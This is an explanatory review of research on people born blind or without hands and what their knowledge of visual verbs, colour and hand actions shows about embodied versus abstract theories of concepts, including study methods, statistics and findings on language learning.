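# What People Born Blind or Without Hands Show About Bodies and Concepts

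## Who is studied, what is compared, and how

People who have never seen use words such as "red", "stare" and "sparkle" in ordinary conversation, and people who have never had hands talk about cutting paper with scissors. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what such words mean to these speakers. In this research, a concept is whatever a person knows that lets them recognise, sort and reason about a kind of thing. Some theories hold that concepts consist partly of the sensing and moving that went into learning them, so someone who has never seen light should have a less detailed concept of sparkling, or a different one. Rival theories hold that people can store the same knowledge in a form not tied to any particular sense or limb, and can learn much of it from other people's talk.

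The prediction that blindness leaves a gap is old. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke (1690) argued that only the proper sense, not words, can supply a "simple idea", meaning one with no parts, such as the look of red or the taste of pineapple. He told of a studious blind man who, after much reading and questioning of friends, announced that he now knew what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought anyone who learns such a word from definitions alone will understand it no better. But he accepted that a blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has given him shape, though not what a picture is. A blind man can also follow a physical theory of light and still lack the sensation. Nobody has a test that compares sensations directly, so modern experiments compare what people know about colour and light, and Locke was willing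 to grant that blind people could have some of this knowledge.

In the twentieth century, educators took up the worry. Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012), in *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, recount a study in which the educational psychologist Thomas Cutsforth gave blind children words for objects and asked for the objects' attributes. Children blind from birth named visual attributes in 48% of their answers. Using words without the corresponding sensory experience became known as "verbalism", and Cutsforth believed that it seriously harmed children's thinking. Later researchers mostly disagreed. Dokecki (1966), in *Verbalism and the Blind*, rejected the premise that words without a sensory basis are meaningless. Rosel and colleagues found that blind and sighted children used such words equally often, and that both groups used them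 more with age. When Chauvey and colleagues asked ten adults born blind to describe their parents, they used visual words about as often as blindfolded sighted adults did. But counting visual words doesn't show whether speakers understand them. To find that out, researchers need to test people's knowledge, and they need enough participants to do so.

### The participants

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, recruited 25 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults. Most comparisons of this kind have about 20 to 30 people in each group. "Born blind" means having at most minimal light perception since birth, and nine of the 25 could perceive some light. The blindness must come from the eyes or the optic nerve, because brain damage might itself disturb a person's concepts. In 18 of the 25, the cause was retinopathy of prematurity, a disease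 of the retina in babies born too early.

Some researchers use a looser criterion and study "early blind" people. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, included six people who had lost their sight by about the age of four alongside nineteen blind from birth; none of them reported visual memories. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, accepted onset up to age five. The difference could matter, because a four-year-old has seen a good deal and can already name colours. *Drawing as a tool for investigating the nature of imagery representations* leaves out the data of five volunteers who had lost their sight in early childhood, because it was uncertain whether they had any visual memories.

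People born without hands are much harder to find than people born blind, and groups of five to eight are usual. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight such people with 27 controls who had typical bodies. "Without hands" describes the eight only loosely. Three had no upper limbs. One had two rigid fingers on a short segment below each shoulder, and no legs. Another had anatomically normal, working hands attached a few centimetres below the shoulders, with no arms between. All eight had absent or severely shortened upper limbs from birth, so none of them could reproduce an ordinary arm movement.

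Many people born without hands do with their feet what others do with their hands. *The importance of brain mapping for rehabilitation in birth nonprogressive neuromuscular diseases* summarises work by Stoeckel and colleagues, who found that such adults had finely skilled feet and that control of the feet extended into the part of the brain that usually controls the hand. Someone who cuts with scissors held between the toes has experience of cutting, but not of doing it with fingers.

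People born with one working hand are a different population from people born with none, because they have a lifetime of experience using that hand. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) compared them with amputees, who once had the missing hand, and with two-handed people.

### A natural experiment and its gaps

Researchers study people who already lack an experience because of birth or illness, since they could not deprive an infant of sight to see how it affects the concept of red. This is called a natural experiment. If people who lack an experience do a task as well as everyone else, the task does not require that experience, though people who have the experience may still use it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concede that their participants might have developed unusually efficient vision to make up for their missing limbs, though they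 think this unlikely. A poor score is also ambiguous, because it may reflect a lack of interest in the topic. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that blind people rarely have any reason to care what colour an animal is, whereas their friends can use a banana's colour to judge whether it is ripe.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be born blind or without hands. Blindness also brings different schooling, different reading habits and a brain that has developed without visual input. Researchers match groups on age and education as well as they can. In the study by Bedny and colleagues, the most common qualification was a master's degree among the blind participants and a bachelor's among the sighted, and women made up 20 of the 25 blind participants but only half of the sighted. Excluding participants can also affect the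 comparison. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, a brain-imaging study, the researchers excluded one blind volunteer whose similarity judgments were far from the rest of the group's. Such a rule is reasonable because the person may not have been paying attention, but it also makes the remaining group look more uniform than the people who volunteered.

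The two cases test different things. People perceive colour only through the eyes, so a person born blind has to learn about it mainly from what others say. A person born without hands cannot do things by hand, but can watch other people slice bread or play the guitar, and hear the results. Normal understanding of hand actions in such people therefore counts against the view that one must be able to perform an action to understand it, but some bodily experience, perhaps visual, may still be needed. Ostarek and Bottini consider colour the stricter test for this reason.

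Some visual words are easier than others to relate to non-visual experience. Researchers note that things that glimmer are usually smooth, and that staring takes muscular effort and attention. A blind person might understand these words through a related experience in another sense, a process the literature calls remapping. Size and shape are easier still, at least for objects small enough to handle. It is hard to see what could substitute for colour, other than something like the trumpet sound that Locke's blind man compared to scarlet.

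### The measures

The simplest measure is to ask for facts, such as the colour of a banana, but a correct answer may show only that the person has heard "yellow" and "banana" together. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues therefore also asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults how likely two things of the same kind, such as two bananas or two cars, are to have the same colour. Answering this requires some idea of how things come by their colours. Asking people to explain their answers tests that understanding further. In sorting tasks, participants group items either by a named property or as they see fit, and the second version shows which properties they use unprompted. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave several tasks to 20 blind adults and two sighted groups, which guards against reading too much into any one task.

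Both the wording of questions and the choice of task matter. Speed and colleagues asked how strongly "people" experience an object by sight, hearing, touch and so on, because they assumed that blind participants would enter zero for sight every time if asked the usual question about "you". Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, had the same 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers list the features of things and also depict them in silent gestures, since a gesture can carry details of shape and movement that people seldom put into words. In a less direct test, Dutriaux and Bottini had participants memorise phrases with their hands either on the table or behind their back. If a posture that hinders manual action also changes memory for a phrase, the motor system probably has some part in how people represent it.

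Much of the evidence on visual words comes from similarity ratings. People find it hard to say what orange looks like but easy to say that it is closer to red than to blue, and researchers can express such relations as numbers. Bedny and colleagues had each participant rate 2,041 pairs of verbs from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (very similar), which took six to eight hours over several weeks. The ratings form a table, or matrix, with every word paired with every other. The similarity structure is the pattern of which words people judge more alike and which less.

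The next two tables illustrate the arithmetic with a small set of invented numbers. Each number is a group's average rating for a pair of verbs.

Invented ratings, sighted group:

| | blaze | flash | glow | twinkle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **blaze** | – | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| **flash** | 4.6 | – | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| **glow** | 4.1 | 2.4 | – | 4.8 |
| **twinkle** | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | – |

Invented ratings, blind group:

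| | blaze | flash | glow | twinkle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **blaze** | – | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| **flash** | 5.5 | – | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| **glow** | 4.4 | 2.7 | – | 5.8 |
| **twinkle** | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | – |

The blind group's ratings are higher throughout, perhaps only because that group tends to use the upper end of the scale. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, or rho) removes the effect of such habits by replacing each rating with its place in the order, from the most similar pair to the least. Both groups rank glow–twinkle first and blaze–flash second. The sighted group ranks blaze–glow third and flash–twinkle fourth, and the blind group reverses them. The groups also rank flash–glow and blaze–twinkle in opposite orders in the last two places. Four of the six pairs therefore differ by one place. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in a pair's places and n is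 the number of pairs. Here ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Identical orders would give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1.

Whether a correlation of 0.89 is high depends on how well sighted people agree with one another. They never agree perfectly, since ratings are noisy and people differ in education, memory and patience. If a second sighted group correlated with the first at 0.83, blindness would have added no disagreement in this example, but if it correlated at 1, the blind group's lower correlation would need explaining. To make this comparison, Bedny and colleagues recruited 303 people online, dropped 37 for careless answers, and pooled the rest into a reference set with 20 ratings for each pair. They compared both the blind group and the sighted control group with that reference.

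A group's average can look ordinary even when its members differ widely, so researchers also correlate each person's ratings with the reference. Before averaging these correlations or testing them for a difference, they apply Fisher's z transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. This stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch together. To measure agreement within a group, they use Kendall's W. They rank the word pairs by each member's ratings, then add up the ranks each pair receives. The totals differ widely if the members agree and are nearly equal if they rank at random. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest possible spread, so it runs from 0 to 1.

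Neither statistic shows what the similarities are based on, but multidimensional scaling helps with that. It places the words as points on a map so that the distances match the rated dissimilarities as closely as possible, and a number called stress measures the remaining misfit. The invented ratings would give a rough rectangle, with strong light (blaze, flash) on one side and faint light (glow, twinkle) on the other. The other direction would separate steady light from intermittent light. The researcher labels these directions by looking at the map. Hierarchical clustering uses the same ratings to build a tree, joining the two closest words first and then the next closest. Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of brain activity in a similar way, and correlates the matrix of their dissimilarities with a matrix of ratings.

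All these methods share the weakness that a person might give ordinary ratings by learning which words occur together in other people's speech, with little grasp of what the words refer to. Bedny and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because such ratings predict how people do on other conceptual tasks.

The main measure for hand actions is recognition. Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed clips of an actress miming 20 actions with no objects in view, starting with a third of a second and lengthening the clip in up to fourteen steps. The score is the earliest step from which the viewer names the action correctly every time. A harder version uses point-light animation, in which the actor appears only as twelve moving dots at the head and main joints. Half of its 40 actions depend on the arms, and the other half provide a baseline for how well each viewer reads moving dots. The key comparison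 is whether the gap between the two kinds of action is larger in people born without hands than in the controls.

A study with eight participants may fail to find a difference only because it is too small. Vannuscorps and Caramazza therefore report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and so can provide positive evidence that there is no deficit. Tests on single people are weaker. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that the standard method for comparing one person with a control group has only about a 60% chance of detecting a deficit as large as two standard deviations.

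## The view that concepts are built from one's own seeing and acting

Theories that tie concepts to a person's own sensing and moving are called embodied accounts. According to these theories, thinking about a sunset reuses some of the visual processes used to see one, and thinking about hammering reuses some of the processes that control the arm. Psychologists call this reuse simulation. It need not replay a memory, since people can combine pieces of experience into something they have never encountered, such as a dragon. In rival theories, concepts are abstract representations that aren't tied to any particular sense or limb.

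If embodied accounts are right, people whose bodies give them different experiences should have different concepts. Laurence and Margolis named this prediction the "different-body/different-concepts hypothesis", and *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* uses the name. Theories differ a good deal on how large the difference should be and which tasks should reveal it.

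### Five versions

Gallese and Lakoff (2005) make the boldest claim, proposing in *The Brain's Concepts* that understanding uses the same parts of the brain as imagining. On this view, someone who could imagine neither picking up a glass nor seeing another person do so could not understand the sentence "Harry picked up the glass". They start from evidence that imagining and doing share parts of the brain. For example, when people imagine exercising, their heart rate and breathing rise with the imagined effort. Much of their evidence comes from mirror neurons, cells in the monkey brain that fire both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches someone else perform one. Some of these cells also fire at the sound of a peanut breaking. A concept of grasping has to cover both doing it and perceiving it, and since single cells in the motor system already respond to both, Gallese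 and Lakoff see no need for a separate, abstract store of concepts.

This version's requirements are much easier for people born without hands to meet than for people born blind. To have the concept of grasping, a person must be able to imagine "oneself or someone else" grasping, and people born without hands have watched others do it all their lives. Many also grasp with their feet, and Gallese and Lakoff describe cells that respond to the goal of grasping whichever body part achieves it. People born blind have never seen anything sparkle, so unless another sense can substitute for sight, they have nothing from which to build a simulation and, on this view, should not understand the word "sparkle".

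The direct-matching hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed after the discovery of mirror neurons, depends more closely on the observer's own limbs. As Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe it, the observer's brain first translates the movement it sees into the commands that would produce the same movement with the same body part, a step called effector-specific motor simulation. The observer then recognises the action because they know what they achieve with those commands themselves. Rizzolatti and colleagues allow that people can also recognise actions by sight alone, but hold that only matching gives an immediate understanding that goes beyond how the action looks. People born without hands can take neither step for hand actions, because they have never moved fingers and their motor cortex appears to contain no map of the missing limbs. They should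 therefore recognise hand actions less efficiently than other people do. The hypothesis makes no prediction about colour, and blind people with ordinary hands have the motor experience it requires.

The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller bases his account on learning by association. Nerve cells that are often active together become linked, so a child who hears "kick" while kicking develops a network that links the word to control of the leg. According to Ostarek and Bottini, hearing the word then automatically activates the whole network, including its motor part, and this contributes to comprehension. People with different bodies should therefore have different networks. For someone who cuts paper with their feet, "cut" should be linked to control of the foot, and for someone born blind, the network for "sparkle" should lack a visual part. Because the activation is automatic, the missing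 part might impair performance even in easy tasks, unless other links make up for it.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou allows more flexibility. In his theory, people store the aspects of an experience they attend to, and later assemble a simulation from whichever aspects the situation requires. Differences should then appear in only some tasks. A blind person deciding whether a banana will fit in a lunchbox can draw on touch and should do as well as anyone, but might struggle to decide whether the banana's yellow is closer to a lemon's or to mustard's. Someone born without hands could recognise sewing by sight, but could not simulate how the thread feels between the fingers.

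Mahon and Caramazza (who also co-wrote the study of people born without upper limbs) give the body the smallest role. In their "grounding by interaction" model, concepts are abstract but connected to the senses and the motor system, and each can influence the other. A concept would survive without those connections, but it might be "isolated" or "impoverished". People born blind or without hands should therefore sort and reason about things much as other people do, with some loss of richness. This prediction is hard to test unless someone specifies what a person with an impoverished concept could not do. Theories that treat concepts as fully abstract, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, predict no loss except of facts that a person never had the chance to learn.

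### Does simulation do any work?

Most researchers accept that words for actions and visible things often activate motor and visual areas of the brain. But this activity might only accompany thinking, spreading to those areas after the word has activated an abstract concept. Some behavioural evidence has the same weakness. In one common experiment, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then decide whether a pictured object appeared in the sentence. They answer faster if the pictured eagle's wings are outstretched than if they are closed. They may have pictured a flying eagle while reading, but Ostarek and Bottini point out that abstract knowledge of the bird's shape would also make them faster.

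A better test is to keep the visual or motor system busy with something irrelevant and see whether thinking suffers. Davis, Joergensen and colleagues (2020), in *Making It Harder to “See” Meaning*, did this with 205 students. In each trial, the student saw four nonsense shapes. Half a second later, with the shapes still on the screen, the student heard a word and decided whether it named an animal. The student then saw a single shape and said whether it had been among the four. The words of interest were 120 names of non-living things, such as "sunset" and "breeze", so the right answer was always no. Other students had rated from 1 to 7 how much visual experience they had of each thing.

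The shape task slowed answers by about 160 milliseconds on average, and by about 8 milliseconds more for each additional point on the visual experience rating. Ratings ran from 2.4 to 6.8, so the task slowed answers about the most often seen things by roughly 35 milliseconds more than answers about the least often seen. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how concrete each word was.

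Any distracting task might slow responses more for things that people often see. To check this, Davis and colleagues gave the same words to another 198 students, who kept repeating a sequence of three hand motions on a table and answered with their feet. This time the slowing grew by about 8 milliseconds for each point of experience touching the thing, and visual experience had no effect of its own. General distraction would not easily produce this pattern. The effects of sight and touch were less clearly separated in the shape experiment, where touch experience also showed a weak trend and one Bayes factor favoured no difference between the two kinds of experience by about 2 to 1. But a direct comparison of the two experiments gave strong evidence that visual experience mattered more for the shape task than for the hand task.

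These effects on speed are small. Both tasks caused more errors overall, but the increase was no larger for the things that people had seen or touched most. A blind person who lacked the visual contribution might answer a few hundredths of a second later but just as accurately. Such a delay would not show up in an untimed task, such as the similarity ratings that Bedny and colleagues collected.

Edmiston and Lupyan found that visual noise, meaning patterns with no recognisable content, made people worse at answering whether a table is round, but not whether it is furniture. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A visual nudge can disrupt recall of what things look like*, Edmiston concludes that visual processing "appears necessary for recalling visual information", although the effect was not large. "Necessary" is too strong, since people could still answer most of the questions and so had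 evidently not lost the knowledge. In another study that Ostarek and Bottini review, moving noise interfered with concrete words more than abstract ones when people judged how concrete the words were, but not when they only had to tell real words from invented ones. Simulation seems to help mainly when people need visual information to answer. Davis and colleagues' animal question was not about appearance, though picturing a thing is one way to answer it.

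When researchers added several kinds of noise to the eagle experiment, the advantage for the matching picture largely survived, so it probably does not depend on visual simulation. Perceptual tasks do sometimes interfere with thinking, and *When does perception facilitate or interfere with conceptual processing* attributes this to competition for attention. People were slower to judge that "The jet pack roared into the sky" made sense while they listened to a sound that seemed to move upwards, because following the sound used up the auditory attention that the simulation needed. In other arrangements, a matching stimulus helps. The explanation is reasonable, but neither result does much to support a theory that can explain both, unless the theory predicts beforehand which will occur.

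The evidence from movement is weaker. Squeezing a ball made people slower to name tools whose handles pointed towards the squeezing hand, but in another experiment tapping with a hand or foot did not affect how people processed hand and foot verbs. Some researchers have used magnetic pulses to disturb the motor cortex directly. Depending on the study, people then responded to action verbs faster, more slowly or no differently, and Ostarek and Bottini found no rule that predicts which result will occur.

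One of the most striking positive results has also failed to replicate. Shebani and Pulvermüller reported in 2013 that tapping a rhythm with the hands impaired memory for hand verbs, and tapping it with the feet impaired memory for foot verbs. *No evidence for embodiment* describes a direct replication with 77 people, more than five times the original number. The data were 91 times more probable if there was no such effect than if there was one.

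Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026), in *Action and abstraction*, used the same tapping rhythm to test whether movement changes how people interpret a sentence. Participants read or heard descriptions such as "scoring a goal in soccer" and chose between a concrete interpretation (kicking a ball into a net) and an abstract one (getting ahead on the scoreboard). In the first four experiments, with 90 people each, the choice depended on whether participants were tapping with the limb used in the described action. The next four experiments, which were larger and registered in advance, found no significant effect. The effect reappeared when the researchers pooled the data from all 880 participants. With the shortest delay between sentence and choice, people favoured concrete interpretations of actions that used the limb they were moving. After a 15-second delay, this pattern partly reversed.

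Solana and colleagues calculate that if the true effect is small, each experiment had only about a 42% chance of detecting it, so mixed results should be expected. They also calculate that four false positives in eight attempts would be very unlikely. This is a fair argument, but they had no firm prediction of the effect's direction at the short delay before they saw it, and they call the pooled analysis exploratory. In their earlier study, suppressing activity in the hand area of the motor cortex did not change people's interpretations.

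Brain damage is a more severe form of interference. Patients with damage to the motor system often have trouble recognising actions, which Rizzolatti and colleagues regarded as a compelling argument for mirror neurons. But such damage usually extends beyond the motor system, and some patients still recognise actions normally. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away on both sides of the brain. Over three years he found it increasingly hard to perform actions, yet he still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. The case for simulation is therefore considerably stronger for sight than for movement.

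### What a natural experiment can rule out

Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three possibilities. Simulation may be necessary, so that a person who cannot simulate cannot use the concept at all. It may be useful but not necessary, so that people who normally simulate do worse when something prevents them, though others can manage without it. Or it may be neither necessary nor useful.

Studies of people born blind or without hands can show that an experience isn't necessary for a task, but not how people who have had that experience do the task. A person with hands may rely partly on motor simulation to recognise sewing, while a person without them relies on vision alone. Interference experiments can settle that question because they test people who have the experience. Ostarek and Bottini conclude from the visual studies that simulation has some use, but they leave open whether the same holds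 for movement. Dutriaux and Bottini's study of memory with the hands behind the back, discussed in the next section, combines the two approaches by interfering with the movements of blind people.

Even the claim that concepts require sensory or motor experience is difficult to rule out completely with hand actions, because people born without hands still see and hear them, and brain-imaging studies suggest that visual experience dominates action concepts even in people with hands. If people born without hands recognise slicing normally, that counts against direct matching, which requires the observer's own motor commands. It doesn't count against Gallese and Lakoff's broader claim, since these people can still imagine someone else slicing.

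Colour is a harder test because people experience it only by sight, and verbs for light are almost as hard. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* treats these verbs as a stronger test than verbs of motion, because a blind person can hear something bounce but has no direct access to sparkling. Yet light, like sound, varies in strength and steadiness. A blind person might therefore understand how a blaze differs from a twinkle by thinking of a roar and a tinkle, while colour offers no such obvious parallel.

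A defender of necessity could still reply that each blind person invents a private substitute for colour, like the trumpet sound of Locke's blind man. But one person might link a colour to a trumpet and another might link it to a drum, so blind people who relied on such substitutes would have no obvious reason to agree about which colours are alike. Ostarek and Bottini also use brain imaging to argue against this reply. The claim that simulation is strictly necessary allows no exceptions, so a few people born blind with ordinary colour knowledge would refute it, even if blind people on average knew less about colour than sighted people. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that there are such people and therefore reject strict necessity.

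## The view that language can stand in for missing experience: the case of visual verbs

If some people born blind have ordinary knowledge of things they cannot perceive, the obvious source is what other people say. On this view, the way people build sentences, and what they say about who saw what, can teach a learner about experiences the learner has never had. Verbs such as "look", "peek" and "glow" provide some of the best evidence, because blind adults seem to understand them about as well as sighted adults do.

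### A blind child who looked with her hands

The psychologist Barbara Landau proposed this research when she joined the laboratory of Lila Gleitman, who had been studying deaf children. Those children could observe the world but had no access to the language spoken around them. In *Interview with Lila Gleitman* (Gomes and de Carvalho, 2018), Gleitman recalls Landau's argument that blind children were the complementary case, because they hear plenty of language but have less access to the things it is about. Gleitman expected to find many deficits in the blind children's speech.

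In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (1984), Landau and Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years old. After a mild initial delay, the children's speech developed normally, and they began to say words such as "look" and "see" at about 30 months. To find out what these words meant to a blind child, Landau and Gleitman tested a three-year-old girl, known in the later literature as Kelli, and four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

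When told to touch a table, all the children reached out and tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. They did so even when told to look with their hands, though they also moved their hands aimlessly, for example by pressing their palms together. When Kelli was told to look, she kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. Told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when told that she could now look, she explored its surfaces. She therefore distinguished "look" from "touch". Landau and Gleitman concluded that for all the children "look" meant exploring with the sense they mainly use to find out about objects, which for Kelli was touch.

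An embodied account could accept this result, since Kelli seems to have built the meaning from her own way of exploring. But she also knew that looking works differently for sighted people than feeling with the hands. She put an object in her mother's hand when asked to let her mother touch it, but usually held it up at a distance when asked to let her mother see it. When told to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned her back to her mother, whichever way she had been facing. When told to make it so that her mother couldn't see an object, she put her own body in the way. By the age of three, she understood that people can see things beyond their reach, that they must face what they see, and that a barrier blocks their view.

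In the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*, Landau takes such findings to refute Locke's idea that people need the relevant sensory input to develop a concept or a word for it. The findings count against a strong version of that idea, but not against Locke's narrower claim about sensations.

The original test involved only one child, which is a narrow basis for a theory. In *A blind child's meaning for look*, Murphy (1987) repeated it with a totally blind three-year-old boy and added the commands to listen and to taste. The boy also explored objects by hand when told to look, and he responded differently to each of the four verbs.

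A larger study casts some doubt on the claim that blind children learn these words as easily as sighted children. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) used parents' reports to compare 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". They were also older, with an average age of 32 months compared with 24, because blind children tend to build vocabulary later. Missing experience apparently makes visual words harder to learn, or gives children less reason to say them, but many blind toddlers still use them.

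### How sentence structure narrows a verb's meaning

Landau and Gleitman first thought that Kelli's mother said "look" and "see" mainly when an object was within Kelli's reach, which would have let Kelli connect the words with exploring by hand. They checked this against 15 hours of video recorded before Kelli used the words freely. Her mother did use both words when something was near, but she also used almost every other common verb then. Nearness could help Kelli tell "look" from "come" or "get", but not from "play" or "put".

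The mother's sentences provided better clues. Each verb fits into some sentence patterns, or frames, and not others:

| Frame | see | look | give |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ at the book | no | yes | no |
| ___ that Granny is home | yes | no | no |
| ___ what Barbara brought | yes | yes | no |
| ___ the book to Mary | no | no | yes |

A learner can start by counting the noun phrases that appear with a verb. Giving involves a giver, a gift and a recipient, so "give" appears with three noun phrases, as in "She gave the book to Mary". Nobody says "She saw the book to Mary", which suggests that seeing a book does not transfer it to anyone.

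The kind of phrase that follows a verb narrows its meaning further. Kelli's mother said "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Whether Granny is home is a state of affairs, which a person can find out or know but cannot put somewhere. "See" must therefore have something to do with gaining information. People also see dogs and tables, but nobody "thinks" a dog. "See" takes both objects and clauses because people can perceive both things and states of affairs (Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2005, *Hard Words*).

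Finally, the frames separate "look" from "see". We say "look at" but not "see at", and "I see that" but not "I look that". "At" often marks the target of something a person does, as in "point at", while "that" introduces what the person has learned. Looking is therefore the activity, and seeing is often its result. By combining the frames with information about whether an object was near, Landau and Gleitman could distinguish all the common verbs in the recordings from one another.

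This way of learning is called "syntactic bootstrapping", and very young children seem capable of it. In an experiment by Letitia Naigles, which Gleitman and colleagues describe, children of about two watched a duck push a rabbit into a squat while both animals wheeled their arms. Some heard "The duck is gorping the rabbit", and others heard "The duck and the rabbit are gorping". When the two actions later appeared on separate screens, the children who had heard the first sentence tended to look at the pushing, and the others at the arm-wheeling. Most children this age have not yet said a verb, but they can apparently use the number and position of the nouns to work out which of two events a new verb describes.

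Gleitman and colleagues also tested how well adults, standing in for learners, could identify verbs from their frames. The adults tried to identify the 24 verbs that mothers most often said to their infants, each from six occasions when a mother had said it. Those who watched silent video clips of the occasions identified about 15% of the verbs. Those who saw a list of the nouns in each sentence did about equally well, and those who had both clips and nouns identified about 30%. Other adults saw only the frames, with nonsense in place of the content words, as in "Can ver GORP litch on the fulgar?" They did better than those who had both clips and nouns, and adults with all three sources identified nearly 80%. Frames were most useful for verbs of perceiving, communicating and thinking. For example, almost everyone identified "know" from its frames, but nobody did from the video.

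These adults already had the concepts and only had to work out which one the mystery word expressed. The results therefore show that sentence structure can help a learner attach a word to a concept, but not whether it can supply a concept the learner lacks. Kelli may not have needed a new concept to learn "look", because she already explored things by hand and could have attached the word to that experience.

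Frames also miss differences between similar verbs. "Peek", "glance" and "stare" all go with "at", so a child could not learn from this pattern that staring lasts longer than peeking. Gleitman and colleagues accept that structure narrows down a verb's meaning but does not fully determine it. Pinker (1994), in *How could a child use verb syntax to learn verb semantics?*, concluded that frames might help a child work out a verb's perspective on an event, but found no evidence that children in principle need frames to learn its content. Gleitman later moved some way towards Pinker's position. She told Gomes and de Carvalho that children learn their first words by observation, and use syntax to build on these from about 15 to 18 months.

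Blind people can learn some of the missing detail from what others say. Bedny and colleagues give the example of a blind person who hears someone complain of being stared at throughout lunch and can infer that staring may go on for a long time. If a sighted friend remarks on a star glowing in the night sky, the blind listener can infer that people see things from far away, and that glowing makes no sound, since otherwise the listener would have noticed it. These inferences depend on understanding the whole remark and the situation, as well as the words around the verb. This account is plausible, but Bedny and colleagues present it as a question for future research on blind children.

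### What blind adults know about looking and light

Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to rate 2,041 pairs of verbs. The pairs included most of the common English verbs for looking and for giving off light, as well as verbs of touch, sound and movement, and verbs such as "notice" and "investigate" that do not specify a sense. Participants compared verbs only within broad classes, so they rated "peek" against "stare" and "touch" but not against "sparkle". They therefore had to make finer distinctions than unrelated words would have required.

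Both groups separated verbs of looking from verbs of touch and from general verbs of finding out, but placed the looking verbs closer to the general ones than to the touch verbs. Kelli, by contrast, explored with her hands when someone told her to look. The adults rated "look" without being told who was looking, and Bedny and colleagues infer that even blind speakers assume a sighted person unless the context suggests otherwise.

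The two groups also drew similar distinctions within each set of visual verbs. The table gives their agreement with the separate sighted reference group, and the agreement among members of each group:

| | Looking verbs, sighted | Looking verbs, blind | Light verbs, sighted | Light verbs, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average against reference (rho) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Individuals against reference (mean Fisher z) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
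| Agreement within the group (Kendall's W) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The blind group's average was slightly further from the reference for looking verbs and slightly closer for light verbs, but the individual scores did not differ significantly in either case. Given the spread of scores, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any deficit in blind people's true average is small, at most about 0.1 on the Fisher z scale. The modest values of W mean that individuals in both groups disagreed a good deal about the exact order of similarity, though blind people disagreed no more than sighted people did.

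Bedny and colleagues also compared visual verbs, such as "peek" and "stare", with verbs that do not depend on sight, such as "notice" and "investigate". If anything, blind people did slightly better on the visual verbs, relative to sighted people, than on the others. If blindness specifically impaired knowledge of looking, they should have done relatively worse on the visual verbs.

Hierarchical clustering showed that both groups distinguished verbs for long or intense looking ("stare", "gawk", "leer"), brief looking ("peek", "glance", "glimpse") and looking in general ("look", "see", "view"). Multidimensional scaling produced interpretable dimensions for the verbs of light but not for the looking verbs. The two main dimensions in both groups were intensity, which separates "blaze" from "glow", and periodicity, which separates "twinkle" from "glow". Linguists had already proposed these two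 dimensions from their own analysis of the verbs. Bedny and colleagues left "blink" out of the scaling of light verbs because it often refers to closing the eyes.

The groups did differ on verbs of touch and sound, about which blind participants agreed with one another more than sighted participants did. The mean Fisher z was 0.71 against 0.58 for touch, 0.73 against 0.59 for sounds made by living things, such as "growl", and 0.52 against 0.39 for sounds made by objects, such as "clang". Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that better hearing and touch give blind people more precise concepts. Blind people's advantages in these senses are small and limited to certain tasks, and it would be odd for them to make verb meanings more precise when the total absence of sight makes none less precise. Bedny and colleagues suspect instead that blind people talk about sounds and textures more often,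 though nobody has yet counted how often they do. Whatever the cause, the difference shows that these ratings can reveal a fairly subtle gap between groups of this size, which makes the lack of one for visual verbs more convincing.

Other methods give similar results. Lenci and colleagues (2013) asked blind and sighted Italians for the features of five verbs of seeing. Bedny and colleagues report that both groups associated spotting something with distance, and that the blind participants described peeping as watching secretly. In another study by Landau and Gleitman, a woman born blind defined 20 verbs related to vision. She explained that noticing involves understanding what one sees as well as seeing it, and that a person could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

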